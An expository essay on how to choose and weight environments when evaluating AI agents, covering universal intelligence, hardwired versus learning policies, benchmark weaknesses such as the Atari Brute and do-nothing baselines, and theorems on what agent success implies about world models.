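# Choosing the environments for evaluating AI agents: every computable environment or a representative sample

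## Agents, environments and the score of an evaluation

An AI agent is a computer system that acts, receives the result and acts again. Examples include a chess program and a language model that edits files and runs commands. Researchers evaluate an agent by placing it in test environments and recording how well it does. If they want to know how capable the agent is in general, not just at chess, they have to decide which environments to use, and that choice can determine which of two agents scores higher.

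Evaluators have chosen environments in two ways. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the universal intelligence measure, which includes every environment that a computer program can simulate. The other approach uses a much smaller set, built to represent a stated population of environments, such as the everyday work of software engineers. Both approaches use the same few concepts, most of which come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how agents learn from reward.

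### The loop of action, observation and reward

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe an agent and its environment as exchanging signals. The agent sends an action from a finite list, such as left, right, up or down. The environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is. Then the agent acts again. The history is the record of all the signals they have exchanged so far.

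Their example is a guessing game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the dollar (or nothing) is the reward. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so a player who always guesses "one" earns 50 cents a round on average. With biased coins, another guess may be better, but the player can learn this only by watching the tosses.

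Legg and Hutter convey the goal to the agent through a numerical reward, much as an animal trainer uses food, because they did not want to assume that every agent understands language. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto make a broader claim in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook on reinforcement learning. Their "reward hypothesis" is that everything people mean by a goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of some such reward. They leave readers the exercise of looking for goal-directed tasks that their framework fails to capture.

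An environment is anything that takes an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. Sutton and Barto count whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. By this rule, a robot's motors are part of the environment. So is the calculation of reward, even when it happens inside the robot's body, because an agent that could set its own reward would have no task left. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, grant that a separate "goal system" between agent and environment would be more accurate, but they include it in the environment for simplicity. Two test worlds that look identical but reward different things are therefore different environments.

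People who build tests for language models today use the words a little differently. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, use "environment" for the available actions and their surroundings, such as a code repository or an imitation of Excel. A "task" adds a written instruction and a grader, the software that awards the score. One imitation of Excel may support hundreds of tasks, each of which is a separate environment in the older usage, where the reward belongs to the environment.

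Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the outcome as the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may end its work by saying that it has booked the flight, but the grader has to check whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide also notes that a test of "an agent" tests the language model together with the software around it that passes on its tool calls.

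### Policies and their value

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action based on everything it has seen so far. Van Roy (2024), in *Foundations for Reinforcement Learning*, uses an arcade machine as an example. The joystick has five positions and each of the two buttons is either up or down, so there are twenty possible actions. The policy assigns a probability to each action for every possible history of screens and moves.

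A learning agent also has just one policy in this sense. The policy stays fixed, and the learning shows in the different actions it prescribes after different histories. A policy can also be hardwired, meaning that its success is built in and does not come from finding out which environment it is in. One could even write a policy as a lookup table that lists one action for each possible history. As Van Roy notes, two agents with the same policy produce the same histories with the same probabilities, however different their inner workings. A test of behaviour alone therefore cannot distinguish them.

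The value V of a policy in an environment is the expected total reward the policy earns there. If the coins fall at random, for example, V is the average total reward over all the ways they might fall, weighted by probability.

"Total" reward needs a careful definition because agents can trade early reward for later reward. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly settles on 0.9 per step with one that explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 steps it trails by 900 to 936. A common remedy is to discount later rewards by a fixed factor per step. At a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 that lies ten steps ahead counts for about 0.42, and rewards much more than 20 steps away hardly matter. Someone has to choose this factor, and Legg and Hutter wanted a definition without such a parameter, so they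 admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, however long they run. A simpler solution, common in practice, is to stop after a set number of steps and add up the rewards.

### From many values to one score

Once a policy has a value in each environment, an evaluator can combine the values into a single score:

S(π) = Σ w(μ) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the policy, μ is an environment, w(μ) is its weight, and the sum runs over the environment class, the set of environments that count. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, gives essentially this formula, with weights that add up to one, as the standard average-case measure in AI. An evaluator who uses it has made three separate decisions.

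One choice in designing an evaluation is which class of environments to use. The class may contain a single game, all the games for one console, or every environment that a program can simulate.

The evaluator must also choose the weights. Version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index, a commercial ranking of language models, combines nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and a general one), with each category counting for 25%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues split human cognitive ability into ten components and gave each 10%, on the ground that general intelligence requires breadth. Differences in reward scale can also weight environments implicitly. Hernández-Orallo warns that if one environment gives rewards between 0 and 1 and another between 0 and 10,000, the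 second will dominate the sum unless the evaluator first puts both on a common scale.

The evaluator must still decide which environments to run. A class may be far too large to test in full, and an infinite class always is, so the evaluator must estimate S from a sample. Hernández-Orallo sharply separates this step from the definition of the benchmark. If the budget allows n runs, choosing the n environments with the largest weights covers as much of the sum as n runs can, but developers can predict the selection and tune their systems to it. Drawing environments at random in proportion to their weights avoids this. The worst arrangement is probably to let researchers pick the test problems for their own system, since the result they report may then be close to the system's best case, regardless of the formula.

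An average also lets success in one environment make up for failure in another. An evaluator who does not want that can instead use the worst-case score, which is the policy's lowest value in any environment in the class. The two scores can differ widely. *A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-4 (2023) an average score of 27% and GPT-5 (2025) an average of 57%, but both models scored zero on one of the ten components, so their worst-case scores are both zero.

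According to Hernández-Orallo, worst-case scoring is robust against systems that score well on easy problems but fail the hard ones. However, a single environment can then determine the score of every policy. If one environment never gives any reward, every policy scores zero. Compromises include using a policy's median result or the value it exceeds in nine environments out of ten.

A similar choice comes up within a single task when an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts. Over three attempts, it has about a 42% chance of succeeding every time and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The right number depends on the use. A programmer who can check the results may need only one that works, while a customer expects the agent to work every time.

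### Programs and Kolmogorov complexity

An evaluator can give every environment the same weight only if the class is finite, because equal weights above zero add up to infinity over an infinite class. In an infinite class, some environments must therefore count for more than others. One proposal is to give more weight to simpler environments, as the universal intelligence measure does, but this requires a way to measure simplicity.

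The usual measure of complexity is the length of a program. A program is a finite string of bits that a machine runs, and a universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program. The reference machine is the universal machine chosen for measuring program lengths, and choosing it is in effect choosing a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on the reference machine.

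Legg and Hutter give the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which has low complexity because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. The shortest program for a trillion random coin tosses, written as zeros and ones, is almost certainly about as long as the string itself. An environment also has a complexity if a program can compute how it responds to each history of actions (or, where chance is involved, the probability of each response). Its complexity is the length of the shortest such program.

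Program lengths depend on the machine, within limits. Programs written for machine A can run on machine B if a translator of fixed length is put in front of them, so moving from A to B adds at most the translator's length to any object's complexity. This guarantee does not hold for every universal machine. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, constructs one that runs a program properly only if it is written twice in a row, which doubles every complexity. Theorists exclude such machines when they choose a reference machine.

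The larger difficulty is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. A search that runs all programs, shortest first, until one prints the string can get stuck on a program that never finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify all such programs.

No cleverer method can exist either. Suppose that a program a million bits long could compute the complexity of any string. A second program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity of at least two million bits. Such a string must exist, because there are infinitely many strings and only finitely many programs shorter than two million bits. But the second program is just the first plus a brief search loop, so it is not much longer than a million bits, yet it prints a string that no program under two million bits can print. This is a contradiction,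 so the first program cannot exist. Vitányi proves the stronger result that a program that never gives a wrong complexity can give an answer for only finitely many strings.

A string's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it, can only be approximated from above. One can run every program up to slightly more than the length of the string, stop them all after a fixed time, and use the length of the shortest one that has printed the string as the estimate. More time can only lower this estimate, and eventually it reaches the true value. But there is no general way to tell when it has, because a shorter program may still be running. Vitányi shows that for any time limit and any margin of error, the estimate is off by more than that margin for infinitely many strings. File compressors also give an upper limit without showing how close it is to the true value. For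 example, an ordinary compressor finds no pattern in the digits of π, although a short program prints them.

### Two lever worlds

In a small example, an agent pulls one of two levers at each of ten steps. In world L, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. In world R, the rewards are swapped. The agent observes only the reward and is not told which world it is in. Apart from the names and the ten-step limit, world L is a toy environment that Legg and Hutter used in 2006, in which the reward equals the action, 0 or 1. In any ordinary programming language, the programs for L and R differ only in which lever they name, so the two worlds are about equally complex.

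The policy "always left" pulls the left lever at every step. A second policy, the learner, pulls the left lever until it gets a reward of 0, then switches to the other lever. In world R, the learner gets 0 at the first step, switches, and gets 1 at each of the remaining nine steps.

| Policy | Value in world L | Value in world R |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 10 | 0 |
| Learner | 10 | 9 |

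## Hardwired policies and why a narrow test lets them win

If an evaluator tests only in world L, where the left lever always gives a reward, "always left" and the learner tie at 10. If worlds L and R are both in the class and count equally, "always left" averages 5 and the learner 9.5. "Always left" scores lower on the second test because its built-in choice is wrong in world R.

"Always left" is a hardwired policy, since its success in world L comes from whoever wrote it. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, describes two animals that behave this way. A dung beetle plugs its nest with a ball of dung. If someone removes the ball on the way, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. The sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to its burrow, checks the burrow, and drags the caterpillar in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a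 few inches during the check, the wasp goes back to the dragging step, and it will do so dozens of times without changing its plan. Both insects do well as long as the world matches what evolution built into them.

### Kinds of hardwired policy

The crudest hardwired policy is a fixed sequence of actions, such as "left, left, right, left", which ignores all observations.

A simple rule responds to observations, but it always gives the same response to the same observation. Russell and Norvig's example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which sucks if its current square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. The rule needs only the current observation. A simple rule also works in Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to get out of a valley. The car can get out by always pushing in the direction it is already rolling.

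A lookup table can take the whole history into account, so it can copy any policy that does not act at random. A copy of the learner, for example, has "right" in the row for "left gave 0". No score can distinguish the copy from the original, which is a difficulty for any theorem that infers an agent's inner structure from its success. The table is still hardwired in the sense that someone worked out its entries beforehand, for worlds they already knew about.

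Training can produce a hardwired policy without anyone writing it. A neural network trained on the same hundred mazes used in the test may have stored a route for each one, which it follows when it recognises the maze. This is harder to spot than a hand-written policy because the network did learn something, but only before the test and only about those mazes.

A policy that learns during the test uses its early observations to find out which environment it is in, then acts accordingly. The learner in the lever worlds does this with a single pull. Most useful agents combine hardwired behavior with learning. As Russell and Norvig point out, an agent with no experience would have to act at random unless its designer gave it some knowledge.

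### The argument from conflicting best actions

The case for a diverse class rests on four premises:

1. The score is a weighted average over the class, and no single environment has nearly all the weight.
2. The best actions conflict. After the same observations, the action that earns most in one environment earns little in another.
3. The agent's observations reveal which environment it is in, early enough for this to be useful.
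4. Mistakes that the agent makes while finding out are cheap and do not spoil the rest of the run.

If all four hold, some policy that finds out where it is will outscore every fixed action sequence.

The lever worlds satisfy all four, and there the result holds for every fixed sequence of pulls, not just "always left". A sequence with k left pulls earns k in world L and 10 − k in world R, so it averages 5 for any k. The learner averages 9.5, which is the highest possible average because every policy makes its first pull without information and so gets it wrong in one of the two worlds.

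Two small changes to the example show why the third and fourth premises are needed. If the agent does not see its rewards until all ten pulls are over, no policy can tell the worlds apart, and every policy averages 5. If the first pull that earns 0 ends the run, the learner gets 10 in world L and 0 in world R, the same as "always left". In both cases the best actions still conflict, but the test measures only guessing.

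The learner's lead over "always left" depends on how the two worlds are weighted. If world L has weight p and world R has weight 1 − p, "always left" scores 10p and the learner scores 9 + p. The learner is ahead as long as world R has any weight, but at p = 0.99 its lead is only 0.09 points, which an evaluator could easily miss in a noisy test. A learner that tries the right lever first scores 10 − p, so it falls behind "always left" once p exceeds 10/11, or about 91%, because exploring then loses more points on average than it gains.

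The argument is also limited, because it shows only that fixed sequences lose. "Switch levers after a 0" is itself a short rule that suits these two worlds well. Suppose the evaluator adds a third world, in which the lever that pays alternates between left and right, starting with left. A policy that switches after every 0 earns 1 on the first pull there and nothing afterwards, because it is always one step behind. "Always left" earns 5. A better policy would recognise the alternating world when the left lever gives a 1 and then a 0, and would alternate from then on, starting with left, which earns 9. With all three worlds weighted equally, the averages are 5 for "always left", about 6.7 for the switching rule and about 9.3 for the better policy. Whether a policy counts as finding out which world it is in or as following a built-in assumption therefore depends partly on the class of worlds.

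### Infinitely many mazes, one rule

Adding environments to a class does not necessarily make it diverse. Alex Altair gives an example in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, an essay on what a policy's success in many environments implies about its inner workings. His class contains infinitely many mazes, all without loops, and a policy is scored only on whether it ever reaches the end. The rule "stay against the left wall" gets a perfect score in all of them.

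The rule works because a maze without loops is a tree of corridors. Someone who keeps their left hand on the wall walks down each branch, turns round at the dead end and comes back along the other side. They pass through each corridor at most once in each direction, so they see the whole of a maze with n squares in at most 2(n − 1) moves. The walker only needs to see the nearby walls and remember which way they are facing.

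A fixed sequence of turns would fail in this class, because a sequence that solves one maze leads into walls in another. But a rule that responds to the walls avoids the conflict in the second premise. Two mazes can look the same up to a junction and have their exits on opposite sides. If speed counted, the best turn there would differ between them. Speed does not count here, so either turn is fine as long as the walker eventually comes back. An evaluator could defeat the rule by rewarding speed, or by adding loops, since a wall follower can circle forever around an exit on an island in the middle.

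Training does not always find the simple rule even where one exists. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents learned to navigate random mazes 3 to 25 squares wide, seeing a 9 × 9 patch at a time. Even agents trained on 20,000 of these mazes did considerably worse on new ones. The mazes came from Kruskal's algorithm, which in its standard form leaves no loops, so a wall follower would have needed no training, although the limit of 500 steps might have stopped it in the largest mazes.

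### How big a lookup table has to be

A large enough lookup table can do as well as any policy in any class, so the obvious defence is that the table would be too large to build. In the lever worlds, each observation is one bit. There is one possible history before the first pull, two before the second, four before the third, and so on. (The agent's own pulls do not need separate rows, because the table already determines them.) A table for ten steps therefore has

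1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 rows.

For 30 steps it has 2³⁰ − 1 = 1,073,741,823 rows. Each further step roughly doubles the table.

Richer observations make this much worse. According to *Intelligent Agents*, a table for chess would need at least 10¹⁵⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms. For an hour of taxi driving with a single camera, the number of entries would have more than 200 billion digits. Nobody could store such a table, and no agent could learn its entries from experience.

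However, these figures count every conceivable history, and a real test produces far fewer. In worlds L and R together, the learner meets only 19 of the 1,023 histories: the empty history before the first pull and two histories before each of the nine later pulls. More generally, if an environment is deterministic (the same actions always have the same results), a table that prescribes a single action for each history needs only one row per step, so k × T rows are enough for k such environments of T steps each.

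WebArena, a test for agents that use websites, has 812 tasks. If each took 30 steps and nothing in them were random, a table of 24,360 rows would cover the whole test, and any laptop could store it. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argues that because agent benchmarks typically have only a few hundred samples, a lookup table could in principle score 100% on many of them. The exponential growth of tables protects a test from lookup tables only if the test can produce a huge number of different histories.

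### The Brute and sticky actions

The best-known experimental case is the platform that Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues presented in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2015), on which AI agents play 1970s and 1980s video games for the Atari 2600 console. They intended it as a test of general ability and reported results on more than 55 games, which vary a lot. But the console has no source of random numbers. On the original platform, almost every game started in the same state, and the same joystick movements always led to the same outcome. Agents trained on each game separately, so an agent could score highly by repeating one good fixed sequence of actions in each game.

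Some of the researchers behind the platform wrote a program, the Brute, to exploit this. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works. The Brute stores every history it has been through in a tree, with the reward that followed each action. It works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the path with the highest total reward. It then replays that path, occasionally taking a random action in case there is something better. Because the games are deterministic, the Brute can learn the result of each action from one attempt, without interpreting the picture on the screen.

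In the 2015 evaluation, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues later used a different procedure to compare the Brute with two learning methods, DQN and Sarsa, in five games. DQN is a neural network that learns from the screen image how much each action is worth, while Sarsa learned from hand-designed visual features. Each method played for 50 million frames, and its score was the average over its last 100 games.

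They then repeated the experiment with "sticky actions", meaning that at every step the game had a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one.

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky | Sarsa | Sarsa, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 | 4,173 | 3,411 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 | 2,098 | 1,851 |
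| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 32.1 | 31.8 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 | 1,340 | 1,204 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 | 723 | 583 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute beat both learners in only two of the five games, Asterix and Space Invaders. A fixed sequence can win a narrow test, but someone still has to find it, and in Freeway the Brute hardly scored at all. With sticky actions, the Brute lost 96% of its score in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders, and it came last in all five games. DQN's scores barely changed, while Sarsa's fell by up to about a fifth.

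The Brute collapses because it can't correct for delayed actions. If a planned sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that every change goes through on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. After the first delay, the remaining actions no longer fit the situation. An agent that looks at the screen can notice that it is slightly too far to the left and correct its position. Randomness inside a single game can thus partly substitute for a diverse class of environments, because it produces many histories that call for different actions.

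Varying only the start of the game does much less. A common method was to have the agent do nothing for a random number of steps at the start. After that the game was as deterministic as before, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still did well. Thirty possible starts amount to 30 deterministic environments, and a table can store an action sequence for each.

Sticky actions soon became common. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for research on learning agents, uses them by default. They usually lowered scores in its experiments, but Rainbow, a successor to DQN, still outscored DQN.

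They do not catch every kind of hardwired policy, though. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained neural network agents to collect good objects and avoid bad ones in mazes. In one experiment, they labelled each object in each maze good or bad at random and then kept the labels fixed. There was nothing general to learn, so an agent could do well only by memorising the mazes. With 1,000 training mazes, the agents earned about 2.0 of a possible 2.1 points on those mazes and slightly less than zero on new ones.

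When Zhang and colleagues added sticky actions to the training mazes, the overfitted agents' scores stayed high. The Brute depends on the exact history, so a single unintended action disrupts it. A network instead responds to its current observation, and after an unintended action it is usually only one square away in a maze it has learned. The overfitting showed only on mazes from outside the training set.

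### Doing nothing and hardcoding in tests of language models

Tests of language-model agents have had the same problem. In τ-bench, an agent acts as a customer service worker for an airline or a shop, with a simulated customer and a database. Some requests are impossible to grant, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes. The agent is supposed to look up the rules and refuse, so the correct final state of the database is its initial state.

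*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that returns only empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had passed 35%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 14 language models on 50 of the airline tasks, and their scores ranged from 10% for DeepSeek R1 to 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, with GPT-5 at 30%. The leaderboard used its own agent software, so these scores are not strictly comparable with the 38%. Still, an agent that does nothing may score above 30%, so it is hard to treat a score of 30% as a measure of skill.

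The share of tasks where inaction is correct determines a do-nothing agent's score, and that share can vary a lot within one benchmark. In the shop part of τ-bench, a do-nothing agent passes only 5 of 115 tasks (about 4%), according to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026).

Removing the impossible tasks would lower the do-nothing score, but the test would no longer measure whether agents refuse when they should. Following the lever example, the evaluator could instead include each request twice, once with a ticket that can be changed and once with a ticket that cannot. The two versions would open with the same customer message but require conflicting actions, and the agent could tell them apart by looking up the ticket. Doing nothing would still pass half of these tasks, so the evaluator should also publish the do-nothing score as a baseline.

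In 2024 STeP led the WebArena leaderboard with 35.8%, over ten percentage points ahead of the next best agent. *AI Agents That Matter* found that STeP contained hardcoded routines for specific tasks in the test. For instance, several tasks on WebArena's copy of Reddit involve opening a user's profile, and STeP did this by adding "/user/" and the user's name to the web address. The routine stops working if the site changes its address format. Small risks like this add up when an agent calls such routines dozens of times in a task. If each call works 99% of the time, 50 calls in a row will all work only about 61% of the time.

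### When a hardwired rule is all the user needs

A user may reasonably not care whether an agent learns during a test. *Intelligent Agents* mentions a robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt, where the lighting is always the same, only familiar parts come by, and the robot can only accept or reject each part. If a fixed rule makes these choices correctly, the owner gains nothing from a robot that explores first.

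A hardwired rule is sometimes the best possible policy. Russell and Norvig describe a two-square vacuum cleaner that cleans its current square if that square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other one. They state conditions under which no agent can be expected to outperform it. The agent gets a point for each clean square at each of 1,000 steps, it knows the floor plan but not where the dirt is, its sensors are accurate, and clean squares stay clean. It then has nothing useful to learn beyond what its sensors currently show. But if each move loses the agent a point, the same rule does badly because it keeps moving between two clean squares. If the floor plan is unknown, the agent has to explore.

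People also rely on memorised routines. Zhang and colleagues compare them to muscle memory, which lets us act quickly without thinking about each movement. To illustrate the drawback, they describe a bicycle whose front wheel turns left when the rider turns the handlebars right, which an experienced cyclist may need months to learn to ride. They think the important ability is to notice when a routine has stopped working and relearn it, and a test that never breaks the routine cannot measure this.

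The objection is therefore right about users who know which environments their agent will face and can expect them to stay the same. For them, a narrow test in those environments is appropriate, and a hardwired policy that wins it deserves to win. *AI Agents That Matter* accepts this in the case of STeP, whose developers wanted to handle a fixed set of tasks known in advance. But a company that wants an agent for other websites learns little from the 35.8%, since none of the hardcoded routines would work there.

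Whether a hardwired winner is a problem thus depends on what the score is supposed to show, and benchmark developers often leave this unclear. *AI Agents That Matter* sorted 17 agent benchmarks into four levels of generality, from agents for one narrow kind of task to agents that work across different domains, and in many cases had to guess which level the developers intended.

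## What success in many environments proves about an agent's inner structure

A fixed sequence of actions cannot score well across a diverse class of environments. However, a high score does not show what kind of policy produced it, since a lookup table can get the same score. Inferring an agent's inner workings from its success therefore requires a further assumption, for example about how large the policy can be or how the class of environments grows.

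### The agent structure problem

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Alex Altair traces this question to a problem John Wentworth described in 2022, whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. In Altair's version, every policy is run in every environment for some length of time, and policies whose performance over the whole class falls below a threshold are discarded. Altair asks whether the policies that survive must share a certain internal structure. Each would need a world model, which knows nothing at first about the environment it is in and improves with each observation. It would also need a planner, which proposes actions and uses the model to predict their results, and some record of what the agent values, so that it can choose among those results.

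Altair hopes for a theorem that would give the minimum amount of agent structure in a machine-learning model, based on its number of parameters, how long it ran and how well it did. Altair would find a disproof equally exciting. The essay does not state a conjecture, because "agent structure" still lacks an exact definition.

Lookup tables are the obvious obstacle to inferring an agent's structure from its success, and one remedy is to cap the length of the policy's description. In the lever worlds, a cap can exclude the billion-row table for 30 steps but keep the learner, which takes a line or two of code for any number of steps. If a short policy matches the table, it must be a compressed form of the table, and Altair suggests that the structure of this compression becomes the structure of the policy. The cap must still be loose enough to allow at least one real agent, because a ten-line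 program has limited abilities.

A cap on policy size rules out long hardwired policies but not short ones such as the wall follower, which only a better choice of environments can rule out. The cap also does little when the test is small. For example, a lookup table that could cover WebArena takes up far less space than the weights of a modern language model, so any cap that allows the model also allows the table.

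### What a growing class rules out

The other remedy is to enlarge the class of environments. As the class grows, a policy that learns may keep doing well even after a finite table has run out of rows. A short theorem makes this precise for policies that run on machines with fixed, finite memory.

The theorem uses an infinite sequence of environments. Each is finite and contains all the states and transitions of the one before, plus a surrounding layer of new states. Each also has a finite set of goals, which carry over to later environments. A starting condition is a starting state together with a goal. A policy's performance in an environment is the sum of its probabilities of success over all starting conditions. This sum never falls as the environments grow, and a policy counts as more robust the faster its sum rises.

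A lookup table here is a finite list of inputs with an action for each, plus one default action for everything not on the list. Each input contains the history so far and the starting condition. The proof then takes three steps:

1. A finite list mentions only a finite number of starting conditions, say c.
2. From any other starting condition, the policy never meets an input on its list, so it takes the default action at every step.
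3. The table's performance is therefore at most c plus the performance of a policy that always takes the default action.

Since c stays the same as the environments grow, the table's performance eventually grows no faster than that of its default action. Suppose a table handles 1,000 starting conditions correctly and its default action succeeds in 1% of all cases. The table scores 100% in an environment with only those 1,000 starting conditions, but at most 2% in one with 100,000, because the default action adds at most 1,000 successes to the 1,000 from the table's entries.

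A policy whose performance outgrows that of every default action therefore cannot be a lookup table. The theorem's claim about structure depends on the assumption that the policy runs on a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The automaton reads its input one symbol at a time, changes state by fixed rules, and takes the action attached to the state it ends in.

A table's default action is the only one it gives for infinitely many inputs. A policy that is not a table has at least two actions that it gives for infinitely many inputs. Some of the inputs that lead to each of these actions are longer than the number of states, so the automaton must pass through some state twice while reading them. It therefore contains a loop on the way to each action, which it can repeat any number of times. The proof calls these loops "classifying cycles". They let the automaton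 sort an unlimited number of inputs by a repeating pattern instead of listing them.

The theorem's conclusion is weak. The rule "switch levers after every 0" runs on an automaton with two states, which pulls left after an even number of zeros and right after an odd number. This automaton has all the structure that the theorem guarantees, and the two loops may share the same states. Exploiting a repeating pattern requires much less than having a world model or making plans. The bound is also useless where some default action is itself very robust. No finite test can establish the premise, because a large enough lookup table can get arbitrarily close to the best possible score in any one finite environment.

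### Reading a world model from an agent's bets

Other theorems show what information a successful policy must contain, without specifying the agent's internal mechanism. An early attempt was Conant and Ashby's 1970 "good regulator theorem", which people often take to mean that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object that even a constant policy, which takes the same action in every state, could count as a "model" under that theorem.

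Their own theorem concerns one world and many goals. Since the reward is part of the environment, each goal makes a separate environment, so the theorem covers a diverse class of environments. The world has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent always sees the current state, and its policy involves no randomness.

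The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or take a certain action in that state, now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals chain these together, and a goal's depth is the number of simple goals in its longest chain. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine, or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy.

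A world model here means an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues extract the estimate by giving the agent a series of goals with two alternatives. In each, the agent must try the action 20 times and get the result either at most r times or more than r times, and its choice of action shows which alternative it is pursuing. If P is 0.35, "more than" is likelier to succeed when r = 2, and "at most" is likelier when r = 15. A perfect agent switches from "more than" to "at most" at r = 7, because the chance of at most six results is about 42% and the chance of at most seven is about 60%. Dividing 7 by 20 gives the estimate of P, 0.35. Repeating this for every state, action and next state produces the whole model without anyone looking inside the agent.

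An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late. The theorem limits the resulting error in the estimate P̂:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

| Depth n | Failure rate δ | True probability P | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| 10,001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0075 |
| 101 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0047 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy must have an accurate model if it does so at very deep goals. For rare events, though, the model's error can be large relative to the event's probability. In the last row, the possible error is almost five times the probability, so the model may contain practically no information about an event that happens once in a thousand tries.

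The goals must differ in which choice is best, because a constant policy would win every bet if they all had the same right answer. The proof needs only about n bets for each probability, not every goal up to depth n. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions there are 2,000 probabilities, so 50 trials for each would take roughly 100,000 goals.

Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals that must come true at the very next step, its policy sets no useful limit on any of the environment's transition probabilities. Many one-step tasks therefore cannot replace longer ones.

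The theorem requires competence at every goal, which no realistic agent has. In an experiment with a random world of 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The models extracted from these agents were still accurate on average, and their average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

For comparison, *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy for a single goal contains N log m bits of information about a world with N states and m actions, as long as the reward is not constant. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, which is just enough to write down one action for each state but far too little to specify 2,000 probabilities with any precision. Many different goals are needed to recover the remaining information.

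The theorem by Richens and colleagues excludes policies that are ignorant of the world, but it does not exclude a hardwired policy that is well informed. The bets show what the agent knows before it has tried anything, so that knowledge must come from its training or its designer. A lookup table that makes the same bets "contains" the same world model. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

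### Changing the world instead of the goal

An earlier theorem is more relevant to unfamiliar environments. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) keep the goal fixed and change the world, which they describe as a network of variables, some of which cause others. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a reward. Before the decision, an intervention may change a variable by a fixed rule, such as setting it to a certain value, and the agent knows which intervention has taken place.

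If the agent decides optimally after every such intervention, then in almost all such networks its decisions determine the causal structure behind the reward and all the associated probabilities, even for variables that the agent never observes. If the agent falls slightly short of the optimum, errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing from the recovered structure.

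A small example shows how the proof works. An agent decides whether to take an umbrella, and it earns 1 for taking it on a rainy day or leaving it at home on a dry one. It normally rains with probability p. An experimenter announces that a machine will force rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. The chance of rain becomes q + (1 − q)p, and taking the umbrella is right once this exceeds one half. If the agent switches to taking it when q reaches 0.375, p must be 0.2. The full proof repeats this for one variable after another, working back from the reward.

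Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them to relearn the job. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms.

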